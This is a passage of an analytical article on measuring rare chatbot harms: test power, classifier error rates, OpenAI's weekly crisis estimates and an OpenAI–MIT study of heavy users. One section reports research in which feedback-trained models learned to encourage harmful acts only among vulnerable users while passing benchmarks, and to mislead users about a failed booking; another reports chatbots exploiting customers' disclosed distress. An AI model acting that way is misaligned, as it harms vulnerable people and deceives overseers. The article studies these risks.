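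Counting severe cases directly would avoid this, but it requires many users. Suppose an update doubles the share of users who become severe cases during the test, from 0.05% to 0.10%. With 10,000 users per arm, the company should expect about 5 severe cases with the old version and 10 with the new one. The difference of 5 has a standard error of about √(5 + 10), or 3.9, so a test of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in four. With 100,000 users per arm, the expected counts are 50 and 100, and the difference is about four times its standard error. The company needs roughly 47,000 users per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the doubling.

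That is fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025, so a large company has enough users for the test. But the calculation assumes that the company recognises every severe case and never mistakes a harmless user for one. Suppose the company instead uses the invented classifier from the first section, which has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. With 100,000 users per arm, it should expect about 1,040 flags for the old version and 1,079 for the new one. The difference of about 40 is smaller than its standard error of 46. To have an 80% chance of detecting the same doubling, the company would need more than a million users per arm.

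Including more users would not remove bias. If the new version writes more warmly, and this alone raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.04%, the company will see the same 40 extra flags even if there is no additional harm. It could feasibly have people check all 2,100 or so flagged users, but they would have to read those users' private conversations.

A seven-day test may also be too short, because it will miss users who take a month to become dependent, however many people take part. A longer test exposes more people to the new version's flaws. In the example, giving it to 100,000 people produces 50 additional severe cases, and the test detects the effect through the harm to those people. Releasing it untested to 500 million people would produce 250,000 such cases.

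Even a large, long and accurate test does not reveal which people the update harmed. Nobody uses both versions at once, so the company never learns how a user in one arm would have fared in the other. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the example of a test in which half the users click under either version. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have gained one half of the users and lost the other. Kallus therefore calculates the limits within which the fraction harmed must lie. If g₀ is the share of users who do well with the old version and g₁ the share who do well with the new one, and the company knows nothing else about them, then

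max(g₀ − g₁, 0) ≤ fraction harmed ≤ min(g₀, 1 − g₁)

In the clicking example, the limits are 0 and 50%, a range too wide to be useful. The limits are much closer together for rare harms. If severe cases rise from 0.05% to 0.10% of users, the update harmed at least 0.05% of users and at most 0.10%. At the lower limit, everyone who was a severe case with the old version would still be one with the new version, and the update would add an equal number of new cases. At the upper limit, the update would help everyone who was a severe case with the old version and harm an entirely different group twice as large. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) makes a related point about expected shortfall. The worst 10% of users in each arm need not be the same kind of people, so comparing their averages does not give the effect on the 10% whom the change hurt most.

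Developers can test for rare harmful replies without exposing users to them. They could ask a model the same question a million times and count the harmful replies, but *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer samples. The researchers alter the model internally to make an unsafe version that gives harmful replies much more often. They sample from that version and weight each reply by the ratio of its probability under the real model to its probability under the unsafe one. If 10% of the unsafe version's replies are harmful and those replies have an average weight of 0.0001, the real model gives a harmful reply about once in 100,000 attempts. The method only estimates risk for the questions a developer supplies, so even a precise estimate will miss the risk to vulnerable users if the developer does not think to write as they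 would.

### Training that singled out vulnerable users

An experiment published five months before the GPT-4o update shows how badly a standard test can fail in this way. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Their main model was Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and in most settings another copy played the user. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for simulated users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. When all of these users rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds of training to encourage them.

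The researchers then let only 2% of the simulated users reward encouragement of harmful behaviour. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or over-dependent on the therapist, while the other 98% came across as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and went on giving appropriate advice to everyone else, even when the descriptions did not call the vulnerable users gullible.

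This model scored about the same on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training, probably because the benchmark questions contained nothing resembling a vulnerable user and so never triggered the behaviour. Expected shortfall would not have helped, since even the worst 0.1% of replies look harmless if the test leaves out the people who receive the harmful ones.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Williams and colleagues added safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data in some runs. This barely reduced the harm but raised benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Using a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In another setting, the chatbot was supposed to book tickets but the booking tool failed. Filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming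 to have made the booking, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which is harder to detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that training models not to manipulate people has had mixed success and can reward subtler deception.

The experiment used no real users, its conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and the therapy users stated their harmful wishes at the start. It shows that training on user feedback can produce this kind of targeting, but not that any company's training has. The April update does not look like an example, because it flattered everyone. If it had flattered only 2% of users, the other 98% would have had no reason to complain, and OpenAI might not have noticed the problem by Sunday.

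Later studies tested newer models for parts of the problem, but none of those described here repeated the training with real users. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied customer service chatbots with a secret instruction to push an option that the model would not otherwise recommend. They wrote two versions of each customer's message, one disclosing a difficulty, such as being short of money, and one saying the opposite. Of the 15 models, 14 pushed the option and 12 used the customer's distress or lack of money to do so. In the nine open-source models, mentioning financial strain raised the rate of this exploitation by 10.4 percentage points, and mentioning distress raised it by 6.7. Mentioning having nobody to talk to made no clear difference. The study shows that current models can use a disclosed weakness against a customer, but not whether training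 on feedback would lead them to do so unprompted, because these models were following an instruction.

Jiang and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise the exploitative replies. The best were right 79% of the time, while language models given only a prompt averaged at most 62%. Half the replies in the test were exploitative, so guessing would have scored 50%.

A model can pose more risk to some users than to others without targeting anyone. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate the safety of health and financial advice from three leading chatbots. The same advice scored about 5 out of 7 when the judge had no information about the user and about 3 when it had a profile of a highly vulnerable user, such as someone ill, isolated and in debt. The researchers did not validate the judge against human ratings on any scale, so the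 direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

Breaking an average down by subject can reveal some of this. Simon Willison quotes an Anthropic study that found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A breakdown only helps with groups that someone has thought to define, and people developing a delusion do not all talk about the same subject.

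### What averages do better

*Fairness through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020) explains that most companies' A/B testing systems report mainly averages because averages are simple and easy to scale up. If a feature raises the average number of visits by 5% in a test, a site with a million visits can expect about 50,000 more. Averages can also catch bad models. The automatic judge that Meta used to train its social chatbot preferred version 12 to the previous version 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, an unusually good result. But average use among active users fell by 2.9%, and Meta concluded that it had trained the model too heavily on the judge's preferences.

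The mean over all users is also much more stable than the mean over the worst 0.1%. Suppose 10,000 users all have a harm score of 1, and then the classifier mistakes one novelist's fiction for delusion and gives the novelist a score of 90. The overall mean rises from 1 to 1.009, while the mean of the worst 0.1%, which is ten people, rises from 1 to 9.9.

Small measurement errors also distort tail-case metrics, because the users with the highest scores tend to be those whose scores are too high by mistake. If everyone's true score is 1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the errors cancel out in the mean, which stays at about 1. The highest-scoring 0.1% of users will average about 4.4, although nobody is worse off than anyone else. A tail-case metric therefore depends on the accuracy of the classifier that identifies the tail. A company could even appear to reduce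 harm by switching to a classifier that misses more cases.

An average is also harder to bias by selecting cases, because an average over all users leaves little to decide once the company has chosen what to measure. For a tail-case metric, someone has to decide where severe harm begins, which fraction to report and which conversations to examine, and a team that wants to release its model may prefer the choices that make the model look good. Fixing these choices before the test starts would remove much of the temptation.

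Companies can use both kinds of metric. *SHARP* reports the mean, the spread and the worst 5%. At LinkedIn, Saint-Jacques and colleagues added a measure of inequality to the company's A/B tests, so that staff could tell a feature that doubled everyone's visits from one that quadrupled some people's and reduced others'. They applied it to all of the thousands of experiments the company had run over the past year and found that changes with no effect on the average often affected some users.

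## OpenAI's estimate of how many users are in crisis each week

In October 2025, six months after it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress. It had just changed ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, to respond better to these users. OpenAI estimated the share of weekly users who showed such signs and the share of messages that contained them.

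| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide risk | 0.15% (explicit signs of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. From that figure, Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* estimated that 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million showed signs of suicidal planning, and 1.2 million had a potentially unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental Health Challenges* added the three groups to get nearly three million. But OpenAI had noted that the groups overlap,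 so on its figures the total could be between 1.2 million and about three million.

Gizmodo also converted the message rates to weekly counts, using OpenAI's figure of 18 billion messages a week. Signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 1.8 million messages, about three for each affected user, and signs of attachment appeared in 5.4 million, four or five for each. The average user sent about 22 messages a week, so most of what these people wrote may have looked ordinary, even in a week when they showed these signs. Messages per affected user can't be calculated this way for suicide, because the user figure includes only explicit signs, while the message figure also includes implicit ones.

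These ratios also provide weak evidence about errors. If the psychosis flags fell on messages at random, nearly all 1.8 million would belong to different users, and about 0.2% of users would have one. The published figure is 0.07%, so the flags are concentrated among fewer users. This could be because those users are unwell, or because the classifier repeatedly flags the same users by mistake, such as people writing novels.

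### What OpenAI disclosed about its method

OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing the features of sensitive conversations and what makes a response good or bad. Outside mental health experts reviewed the guides. OpenAI described the figures as an initial analysis and warned that they "may change materially" as it refines the guides, as its methods mature and as users' behaviour changes. It also said it accepts some false positives to reach a useful recall.

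OpenAI did not give the recall, the precision or the false-positive rate. It also didn't say how many conversations it had examined, which weeks or countries they came from, what the margin of error was, or whether people had checked the flags. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, doesn't provide these details either. (A system card is a developer's description of a model's safety tests.) Readers also can't tell how OpenAI turned labels on messages or conversations into a label for a user, or whether 0.07% is the raw share of users flagged or an estimate corrected for mistakes.

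The definition may also leave out many delusional spirals. OpenAI's mental health guide covers psychosis and mania and, as a less severe sign, isolated delusions, but the published figure is for emergencies related to psychosis or mania. It might therefore exclude someone like Allan Brooks, who held one grand false belief about mathematics for three weeks.

### False alarms among 800 million users

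Let p be the prevalence, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. The share of users that a classifier flags, q, is made up of the true cases it catches and the harmless users it flags by mistake:

q = rp + f(1 − p)

Precision is the first of these as a share of the total:

precision = rp / q

Rearranging the first equation gives the correction used in the first section:

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

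If 0.07% of 800 million users, or 560,000 people, really have the condition, a classifier with 90% recall flags 504,000 of them and misses 56,000. The table shows how the other results depend on the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Harmless users flagged | Share of all users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.0 million | 1.06% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 799,000 | 0.16% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 80,000 | 0.07% | 86% |

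Even the middle row's false-positive rate of 0.1% would be hard to achieve. On random messages from the 19 delusional logs, the labelling model that Moore and colleagues used wrongly flagged 30 of the 255 messages that a majority of human annotators had cleared, or about 12%. Those logs were unusually difficult, and OpenAI may well have a better classifier, but 12% is more than 100 times the rate in the middle row.

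If OpenAI's 0.07% is the raw share of users flagged, the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.07%, because mistaken flags are part of that total. But we can infer almost nothing about precision from that limit. In each row of the next table, a classifier flags exactly 0.07% of users.

| Recall | False-positive rate | True prevalence | People affected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 0.078% | 622,000 | 100% |
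| 90% | 0.035% | 0.039% | 311,000 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.06% | 0.011% | 89,000 | 14% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 0.120% | 960,000 | 86% |

The number of people affected varies more than tenfold, and the published figure is compatible with every row.

The correction formula requires a precise estimate of the false-positive rate, f. At a recall of 90%, an error of 0.01 percentage points in f changes the estimated number of people by about 89,000. To measure a false-positive rate of 0.035% that precisely, with 95% confidence, a company would need about 134,000 users whom it knew to be harmless. If its estimate of f exceeds q, the formula produces a negative number of people. The false-positive rate can also change over time. For example, a popular film about aliens who steal people's thoughts would lead more users to write stories that resemble a psychotic symptom, and the estimate would rise even if no more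 users were ill.

### How errors build up over a history

So far each user has had one chance of a false flag. A company may instead label every conversation and count a user as affected after any flag, which gives long-standing users many chances. If the errors are independent, the probability that a harmless user has at least one false flag after n conversations is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% per conversation would wrongly flag 1% of harmless users at least once within 10 conversations, 9.5% within 100 and 63% within 1,000. To keep that share at 0.1% over 100 conversations, the classifier would need a false-positive rate of about 0.001% per conversation.

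Recall also rises with the number of conversations. If a user has four troubled conversations, a classifier that catches only half of such conversations will catch at least one of them 94% of the time, again assuming its errors are independent. The "any flag" rule therefore suits a company that wants to avoid missing anyone and has the capacity to check many people.

Requiring more flags quickly reduces false alarms. With a threshold of three flags in 100 conversations, only about 0.015% of harmless users would qualify. But someone whose distress shows in just two conversations would then qualify only if the classifier also wrongly flagged another of their conversations. The 0.015% figure also assumes that errors are independent, which they aren't in practice. A novelist writing about a character who hears voices may be flagged every evening, and will pass a threshold of three as easily as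 someone who is ill. In the extreme case, where the classifier always misreads the same 0.1% of harmless users and nobody else, it flags 0.1% of harmless users however long their histories grow.

The build-up of false alarms also affects comparisons over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often the longer they have had it. If the average user goes from 10 conversations a week to 12, an "any flag" count will include about a fifth more false alarms, even if no one's mental health has changed.

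### Checking a sample by hand

A company can avoid depending on error rates measured elsewhere by asking experts to label a sample of its own users. Simple random sampling works poorly for rare conditions. At a prevalence of 0.07%, a sample of 11,000 users would contain about eight cases, and the estimate would have a standard error of 0.025 percentage points, over a third of the prevalence.

Stratified sampling uses the same labels better. The company divides its users into those the classifier flagged and those it did not, and samples each group separately. If experts find that a share a of the flagged sample and a share b of the unflagged sample are true cases, the estimate is

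p = qa + (1 − q)b

The classifier with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags 0.163% of users. Experts would confirm about 39% of its flags, which contributes 0.063 percentage points to the estimate. They would also find a case in about 0.007% of the unflagged users, which contributes the remaining 0.007 points of the 0.07% total. The company can work out the recall and the false-positive rate from the labels, so it doesn't need to know them beforehand. If it labels 1,000 flagged and 10,000 unflagged users, the standard error falls to about 0.009 points, roughly a third of that from a simple random sample of the same size.

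Missed cases are hard to estimate because the unflagged group is so large. A sample of 10,000 people from that group would contain 0.7 cases on average, and about half of such samples would contain none. Finding none would not show that the classifier misses nobody, because zero cases in 10,000 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as 0.03%, or 240,000 missed people.

Most classifiers produce a score, so a company can improve on this by treating users just below the threshold as a third group. Suppose the borderline 1% of users contains 50,000 of the 56,000 missed cases. If the experts take 5,000 of their 10,000 unflagged users from this group, they should find about 31 cases in it, and the standard error drops to about 0.005 points. But this helps only with cases that score just below the threshold, and not with someone like the bookkeeper in the first section if all his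 messages score close to zero.

The experts' mistakes can also distort the estimate. If they wrongly count one in every 1,000 harmless unflagged users as a case, they add 0.1 percentage points to the estimate and more than double it. A second expert should therefore check every case found in the unflagged group without knowing the first expert's answer.

OpenAI has not published how often clinicians agree about which users are in crisis. Its figure of 71–77% measures agreement on whether a response from ChatGPT was desirable. OpenAI calls this fair reliability, but how good the figure is depends on how many responses the clinicians approved. If each approved half, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and 71–77% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.4 to 0.5. If each approved 90%, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, which is more than the reported figure. Judging a user's condition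 from text could be easier or harder than judging a response, but a company that relies on human labels needs to measure how often clinicians agree on it.

### Why 52 weekly rates don't make a yearly rate

It is tempting to multiply 0.07% by 52 and conclude that 3.6% of users have a psychotic or manic emergency in a year. That would be right only if every week's cases were new people. If the same people were affected all year, the yearly rate would be 0.07%. For a stable group of users who have at most one episode each, lasting d weeks on average, the yearly share is approximately

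p × (1 + 51/d)

If episodes lasted five weeks, the figure would be about 0.8%. OpenAI has not published how long users remain in the group, so nobody outside the company can make this calculation with real data.

Combining the weeks also lowers precision. The classifier in the earlier table with a false-positive rate of 0.035% has a weekly precision of 50%. If its errors are independent from week to week, it will wrongly flag 1.8% of harmless users at some point in the year. True cases last for weeks, so the classifier flags the same people repeatedly, while most of its false alarms each week are for people it hasn't flagged before. If episodes last five weeks, only about 20% of the people flagged during the year would be true cases.

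The difference between weekly and yearly rates also makes it hard to compare ChatGPT users with the general population. Platformer mentions that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. This is far above OpenAI's 0.15%, but it covers a year instead of a week, and only one age group in one country. It also counts thoughts reported in a survey rather than plans typed into a chatbot. The comparison therefore can't show whether ChatGPT users are better or worse off than other people.

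Even a perfect baseline would not show how far chatbots trigger or worsen these conditions, which Platformer considers the central question. The weekly rate includes both people who turn to ChatGPT because they are already in crisis and anyone the chatbot has harmed.

### Fewer bad responses

OpenAI's main claim in October 2025 was its estimate that ChatGPT responses falling short of its guidelines had become 65–80% less common. This does not mean that 65–80% fewer users were in distress.

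OpenAI used three methods to compare the new model with older ones. It measured responses in real production traffic and ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each subject. Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared over 1,800 responses from the new and older models. The table gives the reduction in undesired responses by each method. The reductions for the automated tests are calculated from OpenAI's published pass rates.

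| Subject | Production traffic, against August's GPT-5 | Automated tests, against August's GPT-5 | Clinicians, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 94% | 42% |

The production figures are the most relevant to users, but OpenAI gave only the relative change. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 20% of responses to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%. If ChatGPT gave one response to each of the 1.8 million weekly messages with signs of psychosis or mania, the first would leave 126,000 bad responses a week and the second 6,300. OpenAI also used the same guides to train the model and to grade it, so the figures show that ChatGPT follows the guides more closely, but not whether users fare better as a result. The clinicians, who are a more independent check, also found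 an improvement, but their smaller percentages are not directly comparable because their baseline was an older model.

OpenAI deliberately made the automated tests hard by building them around cases in which its existing models did not yet respond well, and warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The August version of GPT-5 passed only 27% of the mental health test, but it did not necessarily mishandle 73% of such conversations in real life. Choosing cases this way also makes newer models look better, as in *DelusionEval*.

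Hard tests are still useful because they contain enough difficult moments to compare two models before anyone uses the new one. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it compared hard-test results with early measurements from A/B tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that the hard conversations are typically very long and already contain bad replies from earlier models. The A/B measurements had wide error bars because the tests were fairly small and undesired responses were extremely rare.

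| Version and subject | Hard test, previous model to new | A/B test |
|---|---|---|
| Instant, mental health | 94.4% to 88.3% (worse) | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Instant, emotional reliance | 98.6% to 94.5% (worse) | Worse, low confidence |
| Thinking, mental health | 46.6% to 68.4% (better) | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Thinking, emotional reliance | 81.2% to 78.5% (worse) | Better, high confidence |

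The two methods disagree about the direction of change in two of the four rows. In the last row, both results could be correct if the new model does better in ordinary conversations but worse in long ones that have already gone wrong. If so, the hard test may better indicate how the model would respond to someone in a delusional spiral, even though it applies to far fewer people.

A similar disagreement appeared in August 2026. By then, OpenAI had added tests in which a simulated user keeps talking and adapts to the model's replies, and it graded every reply instead of only the last. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the share of replies that broke the company's self-harm rules in these tests rose from 3.3% with the previous default model to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol, but online experiments showed no increase in undesired responses. OpenAI released the model and said that it would investigate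 the discrepancy. The experiments may have been too small to detect a rise in something so rare, or the simulated users may have been harsher than real ones. Other safeguards in ChatGPT may also have caught problems that the model missed.

### The missing trend

Platformer hoped that OpenAI would publish new data within six months or a year, showing whether prevalence had fallen. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, quotes an earlier warning from Steven Adler that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. That warning applies to the October figures, because they came with an announcement of progress. A regular series would be more convincing, because a company that had committed to one would also have to publish the bad months.

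In 2026 OpenAI published much more about how its models respond than about how many users are in distress. In February, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced the tests with simulated conversations but gave no new prevalence figures. It put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If the rate of possible psychosis or mania had stayed at 0.07%, the growth in users alone would have raised the number of people affected from 560,000 to 630,000, so the number can rise even if the rate falls.

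OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) includes tests on both representative and hard prompts. For the representative prompts, OpenAI used de-identified data resembling real traffic to estimate how often the model produces disallowed content. This estimate is closer to a production rate, but it counts the model's failures, not users in crisis. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) repeated the warning that error rates on the hard tests do not represent average traffic. According to Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026), OpenAI also released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT.

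OpenAI seems able to produce a series of these estimates. Its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), for a voice model released in July, says that the company's monitoring systems allow it to measure prevalence, and OpenAI already publishes aggregate trends in how people use ChatGPT.

The larger difficulty is keeping the measurement consistent over time. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that the August version of GPT-5 had passed 50.7% of its emotional reliance test. Sixteen days later, the GPT-5.1 addendum reported 68.8% for the same version. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might change, and a change in the test or the grading is the most likely explanation. Comparing one score from each document would therefore show an 18-point improvement in a model that had not changed. If definitions of distress shift as much, the reported share of users in distress could fall from 0.07% one year to 0.05%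 the next even if the true share stayed the same.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a way to use the same measurement before and after a model's release. The researchers draw a uniform random sample of recent conversations with the current model, have the new model write the next reply in each, and estimate how common each kind of bad reply will be. After release, they repeat the measurement on real conversations with the new model and check whether they predicted the direction of change correctly. They also look for important kinds of misbehaviour they had not listed.

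Like *DelusionEval*, the prediction covers one reply at a time, so it can miss harm that would develop over a long conversation with the new model. The check after release can include such conversations, but a uniform sample will contain few of the rarest cases unless it is very large. A company could take the same approach to users in distress by keeping one classifier and one set of instructions for its experts unchanged. When it improves either, it could run the old and new versions over the same few weeks and publish both results.

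Even an accurately measured trend could mislead. If ChatGPT became better at responding to suicidal users, more of them might confide in it, which would raise the share of users with explicit signs. It would help to separate people who show signs in their first week on ChatGPT, most of whom probably had the problem already, from people who first show signs after months of use. The second group could still have become ill for other reasons, but if signs became more common in that group after a model update and not among newcomers, that would be a much better reason to suspect the update than a change in the overall rate.

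## OpenAI and MIT's study of heavy ChatGPT users

A company must follow the same accounts over time to distinguish users who arrive in distress from users who develop it later. OpenAI had done this on a small scale before it published its weekly estimates. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, labelled more than 3 million conversations and tracked about 6,000 heavy users over three months. This is still the clearest public example of linking such labels to accounts. The team also ran a 28-day randomized trial, in which they could ask people how they felt.

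### Twenty-five questions about a conversation

The study's classifiers, called EmoClassifiers, are questions that a language model answers with yes, no or unsure. Five broad ones cover loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, problematic use and possible dependence on the chatbot. Of the twenty narrower ones, twelve concern the user's messages (for example, whether the user prefers the chatbot to people), six concern the chatbot's (whether it uses pet names or claims to be sentient), and two concern an exchange between them (whether they accept a title such as girlfriend or husband). None of the classifiers covers delusions, so the study is about emotional dependence and reveals little about delusional spirals. However, Steven Adler later used classifiers from the same project in his audit of Allan Brooks's transcript.

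Each narrow classifier belongs to one or more broad classifiers and runs only if at least one of them returns yes. Otherwise, the system records a no for the narrow classifier. This is a simple cascade, a design in which a screen that uses little compute selects the material for checks that use more. It suits ordinary traffic, most of which has little emotional content. The researchers ran roughly 36 million classifications, or about 12 per conversation, instead of the 25 needed to run every classifier.

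The cascade saves work but lowers recall. If the broad classifiers catch 80% of the relevant conversations and a narrow one catches 80% of those that reach it, the cascade finds only 64%. Its misses are also systematic, because the first stage may screen out someone who relies on ChatGPT for every decision but never sounds emotional.

Phang and colleagues tested each classifier on a small set of internal examples but did not publish error rates. They present the results as descriptive statistics, not as precise readings of individual conversations. The prompt includes an instruction to disregard a fictional story that the user wants help with, but no such instruction for role-play, so a user who acts out a romance with ChatGPT would probably trigger several classifiers.

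### Following the heaviest voice users

The researchers expected spoken conversation to create stronger emotional ties than typing, so they studied Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. From late 2024, anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 users by voice messages on even one day joined the heavy-user group and stayed in it for the rest of the study. A random sample of voice users was the control group.

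No one read the conversations. The classifiers produced only category labels, which OpenAI stored under each user's internal identifier, without the text. The team used the identifier to connect a user's labels with each other and with survey answers, but not with any other account data. This was enough to follow a trajectory, but it left no way to check a surprising label or learn why a user had changed. The team acknowledges that it could not separate the chatbot's influence from events in users' lives. The rule against reading conversations limited what people could see more than what OpenAI could do, because a search for individual cases would start from a table of labels by account. The study did not use the labels that way.

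Heavy users triggered every classifier more often than controls did, and triggered some, including the one for pet names, more than twice as often. The rest of the analysis covered only the roughly 6,000 heavy users who held more than 80% of their conversations in English. Even in this group, most people triggered most classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations, or never. The signals were concentrated in the top tenth of users, a few of whom triggered a classifier in more than half of their conversations.

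The paper does not state what share of all flags came from that tenth. It also ranks users separately for each classifier, so the 600 people who expressed the most affection may not be the same 600 who sought the most support. These figures can't be scaled up to the 400 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time, because the 6,000 were selected for extreme use of one feature. Still, the concentration of flags supports using tail-case metrics.

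### Who changed over three months

To measure change, the researchers calculated the share of a user's conversations that triggered a given classifier on each day, and fitted a straight line:

Yd = α + βd + εd

Here Yd is the share on day d, α is the starting level, β is the slope and εd is the day's departure from the line. A positive β means the sign became more common. They fitted this line only for users with at least 14 days of use, roughly half of the group.

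Most users' slopes were flat or falling, but a small minority had rising ones. Phang and colleagues conclude that users in general did not change significantly, while a small subset changed in both directions on particular classifiers. They do not report how many people were in each group, so we can't tell what share of heavy users were becoming more dependent, the number someone looking for harmful trajectories would most want.

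Some of the rising lines must also be due to chance. Suppose a user has one conversation a day for 14 days, and each has the same 10% chance of triggering a classifier. The fitted slope will have a standard error of about 2 percentage points a day, so the line could easily rise or fall by 26 points over the two weeks even though nothing has changed. With ten conversations a day, the line could easily move by about 8 points. Among some 3,000 users, random variation alone would produce some steep slopes in both directions. A company could measure the effect of chance by shuffling each user's days into random order and fitting the lines again. Shuffling removes any real trend but keeps the noise, so steep slopes would be evidence of change only if they were more common in the true order than in the shuffled data.

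The way users entered the group probably pushed the slopes down, because they joined on a day of exceptionally heavy use, and such days tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. If emotional conversations rise and fall with use, the labels will decline after entry even if no one has recovered. The researchers warn of a possible bias because they assessed users only after heavy use had begun. For some users, dependence may have formed entirely before the record starts.

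A straight line also describes some trajectories poorly. Someone who grows intensely attached over six weeks and detaches over the next six has a slope near zero. So does someone whose flagged conversations rise from one out of two per day to ten out of twenty, because the flagged share stays at half.

### Why long conversations attract more flags

In the trial, the team labelled individual messages and counted a conversation as positive if any message triggered the classifier. Phang and colleagues warn that this produces more false positives in long conversations, because each message adds another chance of error, as it does when an "any flag" rule is applied to a long history. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so they could look more emotional than light users just because they write more.

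The paper's adjusted score asks how likely a flag would be if every long conversation were cut down to a standard length. For a conversation with N labels, of which m are positive, and a standard length of K labels,

adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The score is the probability that K labels drawn at random from the conversation include at least one positive. Conversations with fewer than K labels keep a score of 1 or 0. If K is 10, a conversation with one positive label scores 1 if it has 10 labels in total and 0.1 if it has 100. A conversation with three positive labels out of 100 scores 0.27.

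After this adjustment, the heaviest users in the trial scored relatively lower, but the pattern across light and heavy users looked similar. Length therefore explains part of the difference, but probably not all of it. The adjustment works less well for finding individual users, because it discounts true signs as much as false ones. A user who admits once in 100 messages that she can't cope without ChatGPT also scores 0.1.

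The check does not cover the 6,000 heavy users. In the platform data, the classifiers judged each conversation as a whole, so there were no message labels to adjust. Longer conversations are probably still more likely to be flagged, but how much more is unknown.

### What the 28-day trial could test

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial in detail. Of the 2,539 people who began the trial, 981 completed it. Participants received special ChatGPT accounts running GPT-4o and agreed to use them for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic, making nine groups of about 109 people. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional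 dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences.

The table gives some of the regression coefficients, all of them statistically significant. Each row adjusts for the others and for people's starting scores, and a positive number means a worse outcome.

| Comparison | Loneliness (scale 1–4) | Emotional dependence (1–5) | Problematic use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
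| Neutral voice, against text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice, against text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics, against free choice | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The differences between assigned conditions are small and mostly favour the voices, contrary to what the team expected. Because people were assigned at random, these differences would normally be good evidence of cause, but adjusting for daily time weakens that evidence. The assigned condition affected how long people talked, from an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text to 6.16 with the engaging voice. Among people who chatted for ten minutes a day, some in the voice group may have talked that long because the voice was pleasant. Those in the text group talked as long without a voice to attract them, and may have been more prone to dependence from the start. Comparing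 the two could therefore make the voice look protective even if it had no effect. Comparing the whole groups without adjusting for time would avoid this problem.

On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but spent less time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so either change could have come from the season or the holidays.

The best-known result is in the last row. People who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, socialized less, and had more problematic use. But the study did not assign anyone to heavier use, so dependence may lead to heavier use, or a third factor may lead to both. If a man's partner leaves him in the second week, he may talk to ChatGPT more and also report more loneliness in the fourth. Adjusting for his answers at the start does not account for the separation, because it came later.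 The adjustment is weaker still for dependence and problematic use, which the team first measured after a week of use, when some dependence could already have formed.

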